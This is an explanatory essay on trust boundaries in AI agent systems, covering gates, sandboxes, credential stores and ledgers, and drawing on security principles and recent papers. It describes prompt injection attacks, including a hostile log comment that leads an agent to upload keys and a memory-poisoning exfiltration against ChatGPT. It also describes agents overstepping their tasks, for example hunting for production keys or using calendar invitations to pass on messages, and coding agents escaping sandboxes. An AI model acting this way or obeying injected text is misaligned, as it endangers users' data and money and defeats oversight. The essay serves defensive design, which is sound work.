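# Trust boundaries between agent runtimes, execution environments and ledgers

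## What are the parts of an agent system, and where do trust boundaries run between them?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes such a system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. The model only produces text. The software around it determines whether that text changes a file or makes a payment, and how much damage results when the text is wrong. In its reply to NIST, Anthropic (2026) wrote that a model tricked inside a tight sandbox does little harm, while the same model tricked in the same way can do a great deal if it has access to stored passwords.

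Authority here means the power to cause an effect, such as changing a file, spending money or reading a secret. A trust boundary is a line between components with different authority, where something must check whatever crosses it.

### The parts

The model reads text and proposes the next action. The runtime, often called the harness, calls the model in a loop and routes its tool calls. Tool calls are structured requests for actions such as a command, a search or a payment. Commands and generated code run in the execution environment; a sandbox is one with restricted reach. The gate decides whether each proposed action is allowed, refused or referred to a human, and the executor carries out allowed actions with real privileges. A credential store holds the keys and tokens that outside services accept as proof of identity. The ledger is a lasting, append-only record of requests, decisions,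 executions and results, kept as evidence.

In a design that separates all of these, their powers look roughly as follows.

| Part | Can read | Can change | Can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whatever the runtime places in its context | Nothing directly | Proposals |
| Runtime | The task, the model's output, tool results | The model's context | Calls to the model, the environment and the gate |
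| Execution environment | The files inside it | Those files | Whatever its network rules permit |
| Gate | The proposed action and the policy | Nothing outside itself | A permission, a refusal or a question to a human |
| Executor | The allowed action and the credential for it | The outside system | The payment or the code push |
| Credential store | All the secrets | The secrets, by issuing and revoking them | Access for whoever receives a token |
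| Ledger | The events sent to it | Its own end, by adding entries | No effect at the time; later, a finding about what happened |

Few real systems keep these parts separate. One program often serves as runtime, gate, executor and logger, and holds the credentials in its own memory. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's guide for companies, attributes isolation to the execution environment and the controls around it, so a harness alone provides no isolation.

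### One refund, from ticket to record

Suppose a customer complains that an online shop charged her 120 euros too much. The shop gives her ticket to an agent and tells it to fix the billing bug and refund her.

The runtime fetches the ticket and places it in the model's context, the text that the model reads at each step. Text written by a stranger thus reaches the model, which makes the plans. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent runtimes' source code, defines the check at this trust boundary as whether the text is safe to place in trusted instructions.

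Next the model proposes an edit to the billing code, and the runtime passes it to the execution environment, where the tests run. The tests execute code that the model has just written, which is why *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, classes the model as an "untrusted code generator". Here the audit checks whether an operand is safe to pass to the executor and whether the action stays within its sandbox, path and size budget. The test output then returns to the model's context. This return crossing is easy to overlook, but an error message or a log can contain a stranger's text, just as a ticket can.

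The push needs a credential and sends the fix from the execution environment to the company's shared repository. This is the agent's first effect on something other people use. A company can draw a boundary here by letting the agent propose a change but not merge it, as in OpenAI's coding example.

For the refund, the model proposes an order number and an amount. The gate compares them with the task and the policy, and the executor obtains the payments credential and calls the payments service. *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026, published by the cloud company Vercel) recommends giving a support agent a tool that reaches only the current customer's data. A tool that accepts a customer number as a parameter is weaker, because hostile text can influence the number. For the same reason, it is better for the refund tool to work only for the order in the ticket.

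The last boundary is where events enter the ledger. The check here is whether the ledger matches what happened, since the ledger can be wrong even when the action was right. If the runtime crashes after making the payment but before recording it, the customer has her 120 euros but the ledger has no entry for them. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a fault-injection study, allowed for such gaps by using a separate observer at the target system to establish what had happened, independently of the runtime's own ledger.

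### Authority and the trusted computing base

The payments credential may well work for every order in the shop, even when the task covers only one refund. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the invoices can keep moving. The vendor and the amount may both fall within the agent's limits, and every component would permit the payment. But renewal means signing a contract, and the organisation never gave the agent that task or authorised the payment. A gate has to stop the agent from using permissions that go beyond its task, which it can do only if it has some description of the task.

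The trusted computing base consists of all the components whose failure would break a security guarantee. "Trusted" here means that the system's security depends on a component, whether or not that component is trustworthy. Authors disagree about which components belong in the base. *SoK* includes the model's weights and system prompt, along with the sandboxing machinery and the storage of secrets. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, excludes the model and makes no assumption about its behaviour. Its base contains the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor, which permits or rejects each action. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) also excludes the model, but includes both the policy engine and the append-only audit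 log.

Much of the disagreement goes away once people specify which guarantee they mean. A gate and an executor can ensure that no refund above 120 euros goes out without a human's approval, however the model behaves. But under any architecture, the company still depends on the model, the tests and perhaps a reviewer to ensure that a billing fix is correct.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model is a poor component of the trusted computing base. A probabilistic check might refuse unauthorised access 99% of the time, but an attacker can exploit the other 1%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who searches for a phrasing that works should do better.

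A complete list of the trusted base can be long. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for an agent runtime, lists the Python interpreter, the storage backend and the host operating system among its trusted parts, along with the human operator when approving an action. The operator is easy to forget, but if the employee who approves refunds approves everything, the guarantee about 120 euros no longer holds, even though all the software works.

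### Why separate processes may still share one side

The seven parts can appear as separate boxes in an architecture diagram and still have no trust boundaries between them. No boundary protects component B from component A if A can, without passing a check, read a credential that B uses or write to a disk from which B loads code, configuration or instructions. A boundary can apply in only one direction. A runtime usually has free access to its sandbox, while the boundary stops the sandbox from reaching the runtime.

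Running the billing tests in their own process does not protect the payments token if they share a server and user account with the runtime, because test code can then read the token from the runtime's files. Similarly, if the gate loads its policy from a disk that the tests can write to, a test can raise the refund limit from 120 euros to 12,000, and the gate will enforce the new limit.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that many agents of the same type as OpenClaw, an agent platform with downloadable add-ons, run the model, the core program, tool execution, memory and file access in one trust domain. *Agent libOS* points out that a tool the runtime starts as a separate local program, through the widely used Model Context Protocol, still runs as native code under the host's account, so this setup is less safe than it looks. A sandbox around everything does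 not solve the problem either, because, as Ubl and Arora point out, it protects the surroundings from the agent but leaves the agent's credentials exposed to code the agent generates.

Running two tools in different data centres does not separate their authority either if they share an access token. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes tools that rely on shared access tokens with broad rights. Two such tools have the same authority at the service that accepts the token, and if a log records only the token, an investigator cannot tell from it which tool made a request.

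A shared writable store can also carry content from one session into later ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS in which text in an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's "Memories" feature. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by including them in the URL of an invisible image. Users presumably assumed that the memory recorded their own preferences, but an outsider could write to it.

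### Five threats

NIST sorts the risks that come from the model into hostile data, planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that still behave harmfully. For placing trust boundaries, it helps to group the risks a little differently and to include those from the tools and people around the model.

The simplest threat is an honest mistake by the agent. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means only the messages that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every message that meets either. In the billing case, the agent might type 1,200 instead of 120, or pay twice because the payments service was slow to respond. The gate at the boundary between proposal and execution must catch such mistakes, while the execution environment's isolation must limit the damage from faulty test code,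 which might delete a directory.

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. It works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks where each part came from. In an example from Ubl and Arora, an attacker puts a comment between ordinary error lines in a log file. The attacker claims in the comment that the billing service has moved and asks the agent to run a "diagnostic" command, which uploads the machine's private key and cloud credentials to the attacker's server. A customer could put a similar request in a ticket.

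This threat enters where outside content crosses into the model's context, and there is little reason to expect that crossing to stop it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart. This is unproven, though the paper can point to many defences that adaptive attackers have broken. Agents can't block every outside instruction, because they need some of them. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a tool's documentation is also outside text, and an agent has to follow it to use the tool. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the later crossings, between the injected text and a credential or a payment.

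A model can also exceed its task with no attacker present. Anthropic describes an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The billing agent might look for the production key if its tests fail without a live payments connection. Such behaviour tests the boundary of the execution environment and the scope of the credentials harder than a mistake would, because the model may try one path after another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore counts the model among the possible attackers of the trusted computing base. It compares the robustness required to that of an operating system kernel, which must safely handle any call from a hostile process. Because the paper makes no assumption about the model, its approach also covers planted backdoors.

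*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies, describes a compromised tool in a scenario close to the refund example. An organisation connects a third-party scheduling component to an agent that sorts support tickets, and grants the component broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions, and the attacker moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The boundary between runtime and tool therefore needs checks on the authority the tool inherits and on the text it returns, which enters the model's context and can carry an injection. If a tool is hosted elsewhere, its operator can also change it after the customer has reviewed it.

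The last threat is a dishonest operator or host. Whoever controls the machine can replace the gate, edit the policy or rewrite the ledger, so the boundaries inside the system offer no protection. The relevant boundary is between the whole system and the people who must rely on its records, such as the customer or an auditor. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) partly addresses this threat. It treats the runtime as untrusted, moves the check to an external service and has both the agent and the service sign a receipt that others can verify later. The protection is only partial because someone still has to run that service.

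A gate doesn't need to know the cause of an action to guard against the first four threats. It forbids an unapproved refund of 5,000 euros whether the request came from a typing error, a poisoned ticket or a hijacked tool. But a limit on the amount won't stop a refund of 120 euros to the wrong customer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what people intended.

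### Two published decompositions

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article about the company's hosted agent service, divides an agent into a session, a harness and a sandbox. The session is the append-only log of everything that happened, the harness is the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls, and the sandbox is where code runs and files change. Anthropic had first put all three into one container (an isolated package of software). It separated them partly because the session was lost when the container failed. The original design also put generated code in the same container as credentials.

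Ubl and Arora divide an agent system into four actors by level of trust: the agent, its secrets, the execution of generated code, and the filesystem with the wider environment. They do not count the harness, which they regard as software that a company builds and deploys in the usual way and can trust like any other backend service, though the agent running inside it is still vulnerable to injection.

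Anthropic's sandbox covers two of Vercel's actors, the generated code and the filesystem. Ubl and Arora separate these because a program that can do anything its language permits deserves less trust than the machine it runs on. They also list secrets as a separate actor, which helps when analyzing credential theft by injection. Anthropic does not list secrets among its three parts, although its service keeps tokens for custom tools in a vault outside both the harness and the sandbox. Vercel has no counterpart to Anthropic's session, the record of events, so someone working only from Vercel's four actors would have no reason to ask who could falsify that record. Anthropic's design protects the record only in part, because the log survives a harness crash but the harness writes the events, so a faulty or malicious harness can append false ones.

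Both articles come from companies that sell the arrangement they recommend. Neither reports a test of its boundaries under attack, and neither makes the gate or the executor a separate part. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026) describes a design for cryptocurrency trading agents that is a closer model for actions that move money. One service proposes a trade, a second allows, limits or blocks it, a third executes or simulates it, and a fourth keeps the log.

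Both decompositions also assume that the harness can sit outside the isolation boundary. NVIDIA puts the harness inside, along with its plugins and tools, arguing that a control is ineffective if the agent can choose not to invoke it.

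## Why must the part that enforces a limit be separate from the part it limits?

The shop in the refund example wants a human to approve any payment above 120 euros before it goes out. It can write that rule into the model's instructions, build it into the runtime or have another service enforce it. The agent can get around the rule more easily in some of these places than in others, which is a reason to keep the check out of the agent's reach.

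1. The component that proposes actions can make mistakes, and outsiders can steer it.
2. The limit matters only when one of those things has happened, because a component in good order would not propose a forbidden refund.
3. If the component can also skip the check, change the rule or falsify what the check sees, whatever caused the bad proposal may disable the check too.
4. The company can then depend on the check only while there is nothing to stop.
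5. To be dependable the rest of the time, the check must run where the component cannot alter it, and every route to the payment must pass through it.

The argument for separation is weaker for accidents than for attacks. If a model types 1,200 instead of 120, the mistake doesn't disable any checks, so a check inside the same component may well catch it.

The probability that a bad payment goes out is P(bad proposal) × P(check fails | bad proposal). A company learns little about the second factor by testing its check on ordinary work. If the model checks its own proposals and accepts a claim in a customer's ticket that a manager has lifted all limits, that factor may be close to 1, however well the check did in the trial. Separation is meant to keep it low when an attacker is behind the bad proposal.

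### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out what a panel of specialists thought this would take. They worried most about a legitimate user who turned hostile and modified the operating system to bypass or suspend its controls. Computers of the time had controls, but their designers had assumed a benign environment and built the controls to contain accidents.

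The panel's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. In the shop's table, the agent's row would allow it to read the ticket and refund the ticket's order up to 120 euros.

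Anderson set three requirements for the enforcing mechanism. It must be tamperproof, because otherwise no one could rely on its decisions. The system must always invoke it. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they could not know that it works in every case.

He then applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system running on a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program called the operating system's supervisor. Most of the supervisor ran with that confinement suspended, so the system did not always invoke the check. GCOS as a whole could not serve as the checking mechanism either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. It was also not safe from tampering, since several teams had already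 broken in.

Exemptions matter as much for agents as they did for GCOS. In Anderson's scheme, any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must be tamperproof and small. Suppose the shop lets a reporting plugin call the payments service without passing the gate, because the plugin only reads. The plugin and every library it loads are then part of the trusted computing base.

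NIST's catalogue of security controls keeps the three requirements almost word for word in one of its controls, which CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces. But that control is not in the catalogue's low, moderate or high baselines, so an organisation that follows a baseline does not have to implement it.

### Complete mediation and separation of duties

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published three years after Anderson's report, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms, which they offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. The principle closest to Anderson's report is complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If a manager approves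 a refund at nine and withdraws the approval at ten, a runtime that reuses the nine o'clock result will still pay the refund at eleven.

Another principle, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse whatever the rules do not explicitly permit. This makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty rule that grants permission tends to fail by refusing, and somebody soon complains, whereas a faulty rule that forbids tends to let an action through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

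Open design means that protection must not depend on keeping the mechanism secret. This principle applies to agents because an agent that works on a company's code may have read the gate's source and its policy. A limit of 120 euros should hold even if the model has the full details of how the shop enforces it.

Saltzer and Schroeder also wrote that a mechanism users can deliberately bypass may be very useful for preventing mistakes but has little value as protection. An instruction in a prompt is such a mechanism.

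Separation of duties comes from bookkeeping and concerns people. A clerk may prepare payment vouchers and issue cheques, but may not do both for the same payment, so fraud takes two people. Saltzer and Schroeder's version for computers, separation of privilege, requires two keys held by different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to compromise what the keys protect.

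A reference monitor ensures that nobody can skip the check, while separation of duties ensures that whoever wants the payment is not the one who approves it. A shop with a tamperproof gate that lets the agent approve its own payments would have a reference monitor but no separation of duties. Under the NIST control in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, the staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions. For the shop, this means that the person who can raise the refund limit should not be able to edit the ledger that shows who raised it.

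Separating duties between people offers protection because collusion is difficult. But two agents running the same model may both accept the same false sentence in a ticket without colluding, and agents can also approve one another's requests.

### Why a rule in the prompt is only more text

In an ordinary program, a customer's message cannot change the line of code that compares the refund with 120. The processor executes the code and treats the message as data. A rule in a prompt has no such protection, because it reaches the model in the same stream of text as the customer's message.

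This leaves the rule with two weaknesses. First, the model may give it less weight than something else it reads. Training makes models tend to favour the operator's instructions over a stranger's, but does not guarantee that they will. Second, the model decides whether the rule's conditions are met. To apply "No refund above 120 euros without approval", it must judge what counts as approval, and a ticket that reads "your manager approved this on the phone" is not proof of approval. Software outside the model can check for an approval record with a valid signature.

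Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested how well a rule in the system prompt holds by itself. Three hosted models, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, received the same prompt, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 cases five times at temperature 0, the setting meant to make answers most repeatable. Thirty cases were ordinary work and 30 were openly dangerous, such as deleting protected files. Another 59 were bypass attempts, which disguised a dangerous command, for instance by shortening a file name or using Python instead of the command shell. The rest involved altered or reused approvals and deliberately broken conditions. Of 2,250 calls, 2,249 completed and 2,164 gave a decision that Jing could interpret.

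The models permitted openly dangerous operations in 78.1% of decisions (349 of 447) and bypass attempts in 94.7%. By the majority of its five answers, Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 of the 59 bypass cases, while DeepSeek permitted 56 and GPT-6 Astra permitted all 59.

The models could execute, refuse or ask for confirmation, and Jing's headline figures count asking as executing. He assumes that an agent with no human present will grant its own request. But the models had been instructed to ask. By this count GPT-6 Astra "permitted" every dangerous operation, although it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of its answers across all the cases. So 78.1% is the share of dangerous operations that the models did not refuse, and the share in which they disobeyed the prompt must be lower. Jing's count is reasonable for an agent running unattended overnight, but too pessimistic for a shop whose runtime sends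 each question to an employee and waits for an answer.

The inconsistency between runs is harder to explain away. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 48.7 to 71.3% of cases. GPT-6 Astra never refused, so in at least 28.7% of cases it must have executed the command on one run and asked for approval on another, given identical text. Some of those cases were harmless commands, for which either answer would do, but an attacker can resubmit a harmful command in the hope that a later run will execute it.

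Jing, an independent researcher working alone, has submitted the paper, but it has not been peer reviewed. He used only one system prompt, and another might do better. He wrote the cases himself for one Windows machine. The companies that host the models can change them without notice. The models judged each case in isolation, so the experiment does not show how often they would propose such commands during real work.

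In work on robots controlled by language models, Shaikh and Virkki found that persona prompts intended only for dialogue altered safety-relevant navigation decisions, even without an attacker, because the same model handled both. Adaptive attackers have also broken many prompt-level defences. Together, these findings support the general conclusion that a prompt can ask a model to follow a rule but cannot enforce it. That conclusion is much better supported than Jing's percentages.

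### Could one domain with different rules be enough?

A company might keep everything in one trust domain and apply strict rules to payments and loose ones to everything else. Xi (2026) concedes in *Persona—Execution Separation* that this is logically possible. Access-control systems have long applied different rules to different types of object.

Xi's concern is auditing. Operators in a financial firm want to change an agent's persona (its instructions, tone and self-presentation) weekly or even daily, while auditors want a stable account of what the agent does to client records. Xi proposes putting the persona and task execution in separate trust domains, joined by a controlled bridge. The persona's side can start a task and see its status, but client data stay on the execution side, with an exception for masked data.

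Xi objects that in a single domain, changing the agent's persona and changing what it does both mean editing prompt text. If an operator adds "be generous with unhappy customers", the edit might affect the agent's tone or the size of its refunds, and the text doesn't specify which. To apply different rules to the two kinds of change reliably, the single domain would need labels showing which kind each edit is, a gate outside the model's context, and an audit record that stays the same when the persona changes. He contends that a company that builds all of these has rebuilt the separation inside one domain, with its parts more tightly entangled.

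This is a good argument for taking the rule out of the prompt, but it does not settle how far away the rule should go, because a few lines of ordinary code inside the runtime are already outside the model's context. Xi's tests don't settle this either. He reproduced the separation with five models from four providers, and the bridge took less than 0.2% of total running time, so overhead is not much of an objection. But the persona also had no effect on the governed execution path in an older build from before the separation, because nobody had connected the two. Xi describes this as decoupling by omission, and a later change to the software could undo it without anyone noticing. His evidence also comes from a pilot system by one author.

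So one domain with differentiated rules can be enough if the agent can't edit the rules or the labels that decide which rule applies. This is Anderson's requirement of tamperproofness. Xi considers a single domain defensible and says it requires fewer resources, unless several people operate the agent, someone must audit its actions and its persona changes often. Those conditions are specific to his pattern, and a single user whose agent can spend money has reason to protect the limit even if no one audits the agent.

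### Can a second model stand guard?

A guard model reads an agent's proposed action, or the material the agent has read, and judges whether the action should go ahead. It can run on another machine with its own credentials so that the agent cannot tamper with it, which is an improvement by Anderson's criteria. But an attacker can still use text to steer the guard, just as they can steer the agent.

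A guard model adds less protection when it fails on the same inputs as the agent. Suppose an injection succeeds against the agent 1% of the time, and the guard misses 1% of bad actions. If the failures are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets through. If half of the injections that fool the agent also fool the guard, one in 200 gets through, compared with one in 100 without a guard. Similar training makes shared failures likely, and so does letting the guard read the ticket. A shop can reduce the overlap by showing the guard only the task, the order and the proposed refund, though some of the attacker's text may remain, for example in a field that explains the reason for the refund.

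Jing's experiment applies directly to guards because his models, like guards, judged commands they had not proposed. Results for purpose-built guards can look much better. Jing cites Task Shield, which checks whether each instruction and tool call contributes to the user's goal. Its developers reported that 2.07% of attacks succeeded on the AgentDojo benchmark, while the agent completed 69.79% of its tasks. That low rate was measured on a fixed set of attacks, so it gives less assurance against someone who can keep rewording an attack until it works.

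Guards do catch things that fixed rules miss. A rule that searches for the name of a protected file will miss a shortened form of it, whereas a model may identify what the command does. However, a model may accept a sentence that sounds like authorisation, while a rule that compares numbers is unaffected by it. Jing therefore suggests combining them, with the fixed rules making the final decision on whatever can be listed in advance, though he has not tested the combination.

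A guard should be able to refuse an action or refer it to a human, but never to permit something the fixed rules forbid. If the guard is fooled, the shop is then no worse off than it would be without one, apart from the cost and any false alarms. Similarly, the standard Jing cites from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, requires that application logic or a policy engine, not the model, make access decisions for agents.

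### Would a better-trained model need no gate?

Models may become so reliable that checking them isn't worth the effort. This is already plausible for some work. If an agent only drafts replies that an employee reads before sending, a rule in the prompt may be enough.

Training makes bad refund proposals less frequent, while a gate limits how much each one can cost. A shop that makes 50,000 refunds a year with a model that goes wrong once in 100,000 should expect one bad refund every two years. A gate caps that refund at 120 euros unless a human approves more. Without the gate, the refund can be as large as the payments credential allows, and an attacker who finds a phrasing that works will reuse it.

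Testing alone also can't show that the model is good enough. Anderson's panel dealt with this problem when it discussed "tiger teams", specialists hired to break into a system. If such a team fails, the security of the system is still unknown, and the same holds for a model that passes every test of its resistance to injection. A person can read all of a small gate, which isn't possible with a model. Jing's gate has 1,635 lines of Python and 17 rules. Running attacks against it still exposed four defects that design review had missed. But a correction to the gate stays in place when the shop changes models, whereas confidence in a model has to be earned again with each new version.

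Ziv Karliner argues in a September 2026 commentary for SC Media that being right about an action does not give an agent permission to take it. An agent that reconciles invoices, for example, might correctly conclude that changing a supplier's bank details would resolve a discrepancy, but it would still need permission to make the change. Karliner heads Pillar Security, which sells security for agents, but his argument does not depend on how good the model is. A company may want a human to decide on payments because the human answers for them.

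The objection does hold for the correctness of the billing fix, which no gate can guarantee.

### Degrees of separation

Separation comes in degrees. We can compare them by assuming the worst case, in which an attacker controls everything the model writes and all the code it runs in the execution environment.

| Where the check runs | What the compromised agent must also defeat | What the check and the agent still share |
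|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Nothing | Everything |
| In the runtime's own process | The runtime's code, through a bug, a plugin or a writable settings file | Memory, files and credentials |
| In a separate process with its own user account | File permissions, or the interface through which the gate takes requests | Kernel, machine and administrators |
| In the operating system's kernel | The kernel, or a gap in its rules | Machine and administrators |
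| On a separate machine | A network service, or the system that installs software on both machines | Administrators, and often a cloud account |
| In a separate organisation | Another organisation's staff, keys and controls | The content of the request |

Moving a limit from the prompt to a line of code in the runtime takes little work and greatly improves security, because text in a ticket can no longer change the limit by persuading the model. An attacker must now run code inside the runtime or edit something the runtime trusts, such as the file that holds the limit.

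A separate process can be a protected subsystem, Saltzer and Schroeder's term for a program that has its own data and that others can enter only at designated points. The gate keeps the policy and the payments token under its own account and accepts only requests to refund a given amount on a given order. The attacker must find a flaw in how the gate reads requests, or another path to its files. Such paths are easy to overlook. Two attacks that Jing ran without a sandbox reached his live installation through an administrative network share and deleted a protected file. His monitoring detected the change, and he restored the file.

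A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. A check there is hard to skip, but it has little information about the purpose of an action. At that level, an encrypted request to refund 120 euros looks much the same as one for 12,000. The rules can have gaps as well. The operating-system sandbox that Jing tested blocked all writes outside the agent's workspace, yet it let the agent delete a file outside it on a different disk volume and reported no error.

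Anderson's panel had already recommended studying virtual machines and physically separate computers. If the gate runs on another machine, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the agent's kernel must also get through whatever connects the two machines. For the billing agent, that could be the code repository. If the repository holds the gate's source code and the company automatically installs every change the agent pushes, the agent can rewrite its own limit without attacking the second machine. Karliner reports seven similar case studies, in which restricted coding agents got out of their sandboxes through trusted software outside that acted on their output.

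Of these, only a separate organisation also restrains the shop itself. If the payments provider caps refunds made with the shop's token at 120 euros, the cap holds against a dishonest employee and even against an attacker who controls all of the shop's computers. It fails if anyone can use the shop's administrator login to have it lifted.

The provider, however, does not have the ticket, so it cannot tell whether the refund belongs to the customer who complained. The shop's own gate can identify the order the ticket concerns, but a compromised agent can reach it more easily. It therefore makes sense for the provider to cap the amount and for the shop's gate to check that the refund matches the order.

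## At which point on its way should an action be checked?

A company can check an action at five common points between the model's proposal and the action's effect: a hook in the runtime, a proxy in front of the tools, the operating system's sandbox, the network exit, and the service that receives the request. Different information is available at each, as we can see by following two of the billing agent's actions past all five. The first is the 120-euro refund. In the second, after the tests, the agent runs a clean-up script it has written, and because of a wrong path the script deletes last year's invoices along with the temporary files.

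### Two actions, five checkpoints

A runtime hook is a function that the runtime calls just before it carries out a tool call. It can read the whole conversation, so it can compare the refund with the ticket and the shop's instructions. For the deletion, the tool call contains only a short command that starts the script, with no mention of invoices, so the hook would have to work out from the script's code which files the script will delete.

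A tool proxy is a separate program that receives tool calls and passes on the permitted ones. It gets the tool's name and arguments, plus whatever else the company arranges to send it, such as the order number from the ticket. If the agent deletes files through a delete tool, the proxy can check the path. If it uses a command shell instead, the proxy gets the same uninformative command that the hook gets.

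The sandbox checks actions while the script is running. When the script tries to delete an invoice, the sandbox can block the deletion because the file is outside the permitted folders, no matter how the script got the path. For the refund, it can only allow or block a connection to the payments service.

Outgoing traffic then passes through the network exit, which can restrict the agent to a list of approved services. The exit can read the amount of the refund only if it decrypts the traffic, and it can't check a deletion on the agent's own disk, which never passes through it.

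The payments service receives the refund in its final form and may also have records of refunds on the same order by employees or other agents, but it does not have the ticket. Similarly, if the invoices are on a file server, that server can refuse deletions from the agent's account or keep old versions.

| Checkpoint | What it can inspect | What it lacks | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
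| Runtime hook | The task, the conversation and the proposed call | What a script does once it runs | Anyone who can change the runtime, its plugins or its settings |
| Tool proxy | The tool's name and arguments, and earlier calls if it stores them | Effects inside a tool, and calls that take another route | The proxy's administrator |
| Operating-system sandbox | Files, processes and connections as programs use them | The ticket, and the meaning of an encrypted request | The machine's administrator, or whoever sets the agent's launch options |
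| Network exit | The destination, and the content if it decrypts traffic | Local effects and the purpose of a request | The network's administrator |
| Receiving service | The final request and the state of the order or file | The task that led to the request | The service's operator, or a customer's administrator where the rule is a setting |

A check near the model has information about an action's purpose, while a check near the resource has information about its effect. For example, whether this customer should get 120 euros depends on the ticket, but which files are deleted depends on the running script. Similarly, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (introduced below) notes that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected prompt can still cause sensitive data to be sent in a plausible message.

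Moving a check therefore trades one kind of information for the other. A system can instead carry information along the route, for instance by sending the ticket's order number to the proxy, or by running a command on trial and inspecting its effects before they become permanent. Several research systems take one of these approaches.

### Typed requests and command strings

A command string is text that a shell interprets. A typed request names an operation and fills in fields of fixed types, for example a refund with an order number, an amount and a currency. A gate can enforce a limit on a typed refund by comparing the amount with the limit. To enforce the same limit on a command string, it has to predict what the shell will do. This is difficult because the same operation can be written in many ways, and the important part may be in a file that the string only names.

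Jing's policy gate accepts both typed requests and command strings. A typed request consists of an operation from a closed list, full file paths and typed arguments. When the gate accepted only typed requests, 4 of 18 attacks succeeded (22.2%, 95% confidence interval 9 to 45%), against 51 of 117 (43.6%) for a gate that examined command strings. The two rates are not comparable, because the smaller test left out the 99 attacks that had no typed form. An agent that can submit only typed requests cannot submit those 99 attacks, but it also cannot do legitimate work that needs a shell.

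Typed requests help only if the executor does exactly what they describe. A tool called "run command" with a single text field technically takes a typed request, but checking that request means checking a command string.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole defence on typed tool calls. A policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments. Ordinary code checks each call against the policy and blocks any call that matches no rule. For the shop, a rule could permit a refund only if the order is the one in the ticket and the amount is at most 120 euros.

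Since different tasks need different permissions, a language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether a change would permit anything new. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, but changes that add any need approval.

In the running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy permits only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail on Slack, so the model proposes permission to read mail and post to Slack, and an approver has to agree. Once the agent has Alice's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow posts only to her, without anyone's approval. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if the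 injection leads the model that writes the policy to propose permission to send email, the approver can refuse it, because additions need approval.

Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with injected instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before, and that only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

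*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 paper that reviews such defences, raises three objections to Progent. First, Progent checks only tool calls, so it does not address attacks on the agent's text answers. A billing agent could falsely promise a customer a refund without calling any tool. Second, the guarantees depend on correct policies, which people often get wrong. Third, hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. Requiring approval for additions largely meets this third objection, provided the approver does not agree to everything. One of Progent's settings approves all additions automatically, which removes this protection. The guarantee that permissions never grow unnoticed covers only changes to the initial policy, so it does not help if the model makes that policy too broad.

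### Checking where a value came from

A refund call can be correctly formed and still contain an order number that an attacker supplied. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, addresses this by tracking where each value came from. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan, while a quarantined model without access to tools processes untrusted material such as emails. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks the origin of the data and applies the security policy before every tool call.

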